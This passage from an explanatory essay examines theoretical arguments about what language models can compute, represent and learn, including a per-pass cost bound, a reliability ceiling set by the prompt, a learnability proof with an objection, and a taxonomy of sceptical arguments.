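operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The paper concludes that a model cannot correctly carry out, or verify, a task that requires more. For a single pass over long inputs, the principle is sound, and Davidovich and Ringel also give a cost that grows with the square of the input length.

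The conclusion doesn't extend to everything a model can do, because each token in a chain of thought adds another pass, and code that the model writes can run for as long as the user allows. The count also excludes little at everyday sizes. One pass through a large model takes billions of operations, while the schoolbook method for multiplying two 10-by-10 tables of numbers takes 1,000 multiplications. How we measure the input also matters. The same method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n tables, but a prompt that contains them has 2n² numbers, so the work grows more slowly than the square of the prompt's length. The argument only rules out being correct on every input, so a model could still be right on most of them.

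The information in the prompt also limits how reliable a model can be. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the output that the prompt can resolve, and proves that no model can exceed it. The ceiling is low for creative writing, where the prompt leaves much undecided. It is 1 for arithmetic and formal proofs, where the prompt determines what counts as correct, so missing information cannot explain wrong answers to sums or formulas. A task with a ceiling of 1 can still be hard. For example, a large number has only one set of prime factors, but finding them can be difficult.

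Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a more ambitious argument in 2024, presenting a formal proof that systems like language models cannot learn to reach human-level intelligence from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, summarises the proof and an objection that Guerzhoy had published separately. According to the objection, the proof shows that, under standard assumptions, such systems cannot learn some of the functions that a polynomial-time process can sample, but not that human language is among the functions they cannot learn.

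If this summary is accurate, the objection is decisive against the headline claim. Sums also come from a process that is easy to sample, and networks can learn them. A proof of the conclusion about people would therefore have to use some property of human behaviour that sums lack. The encrypted messages in Fortnow's example have such a property, because learning to decode them would break a cipher, but nobody has shown anything comparable for ordinary conversation.

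Guerzhoy also sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they would establish:

| Claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|
| No computer can produce it | Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
| Producing it may take too many steps | Fodor's argument from the frame problem, which is to work out what an action leaves unchanged |
| Models could represent the skill but cannot learn it from feasible data | LeCun's argument that models need a model of the world |
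| Models cannot represent the skill | The "stochastic parrots" comparison with programs that predict from the last few words |
| It is not a computation | Bender and Koller's claim that text alone cannot lead to meaning |

Many arguments that seem to be about what models can represent are, in this classification, about what they can learn. The same is true of several experiments on the claim that models solve a different problem. BERT could represent the correct logical procedure but learned to count rules, and networks that could have multiplied in A4 × Z5 learned only part of the product. Theorems about what models can represent cannot explain such failures. Theorems about learning could explain them if they covered the actual training data and method, but the existing ones mostly cover simplified networks or artificial tasks.

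Guerzhoy also questions whether sceptics may assume that P and NP differ. On a physicalist view, human language arose through an ordinary physical process, so if producing it were intractable, either P would equal NP or something exponentially unlikely must have happened on Earth. This reply is weaker than it looks, because intractability describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, and the evolution of one species on one planet is a single case of fixed size. Even if the work grows exponentially, it can still be completed for one such case, especially over billions of years.
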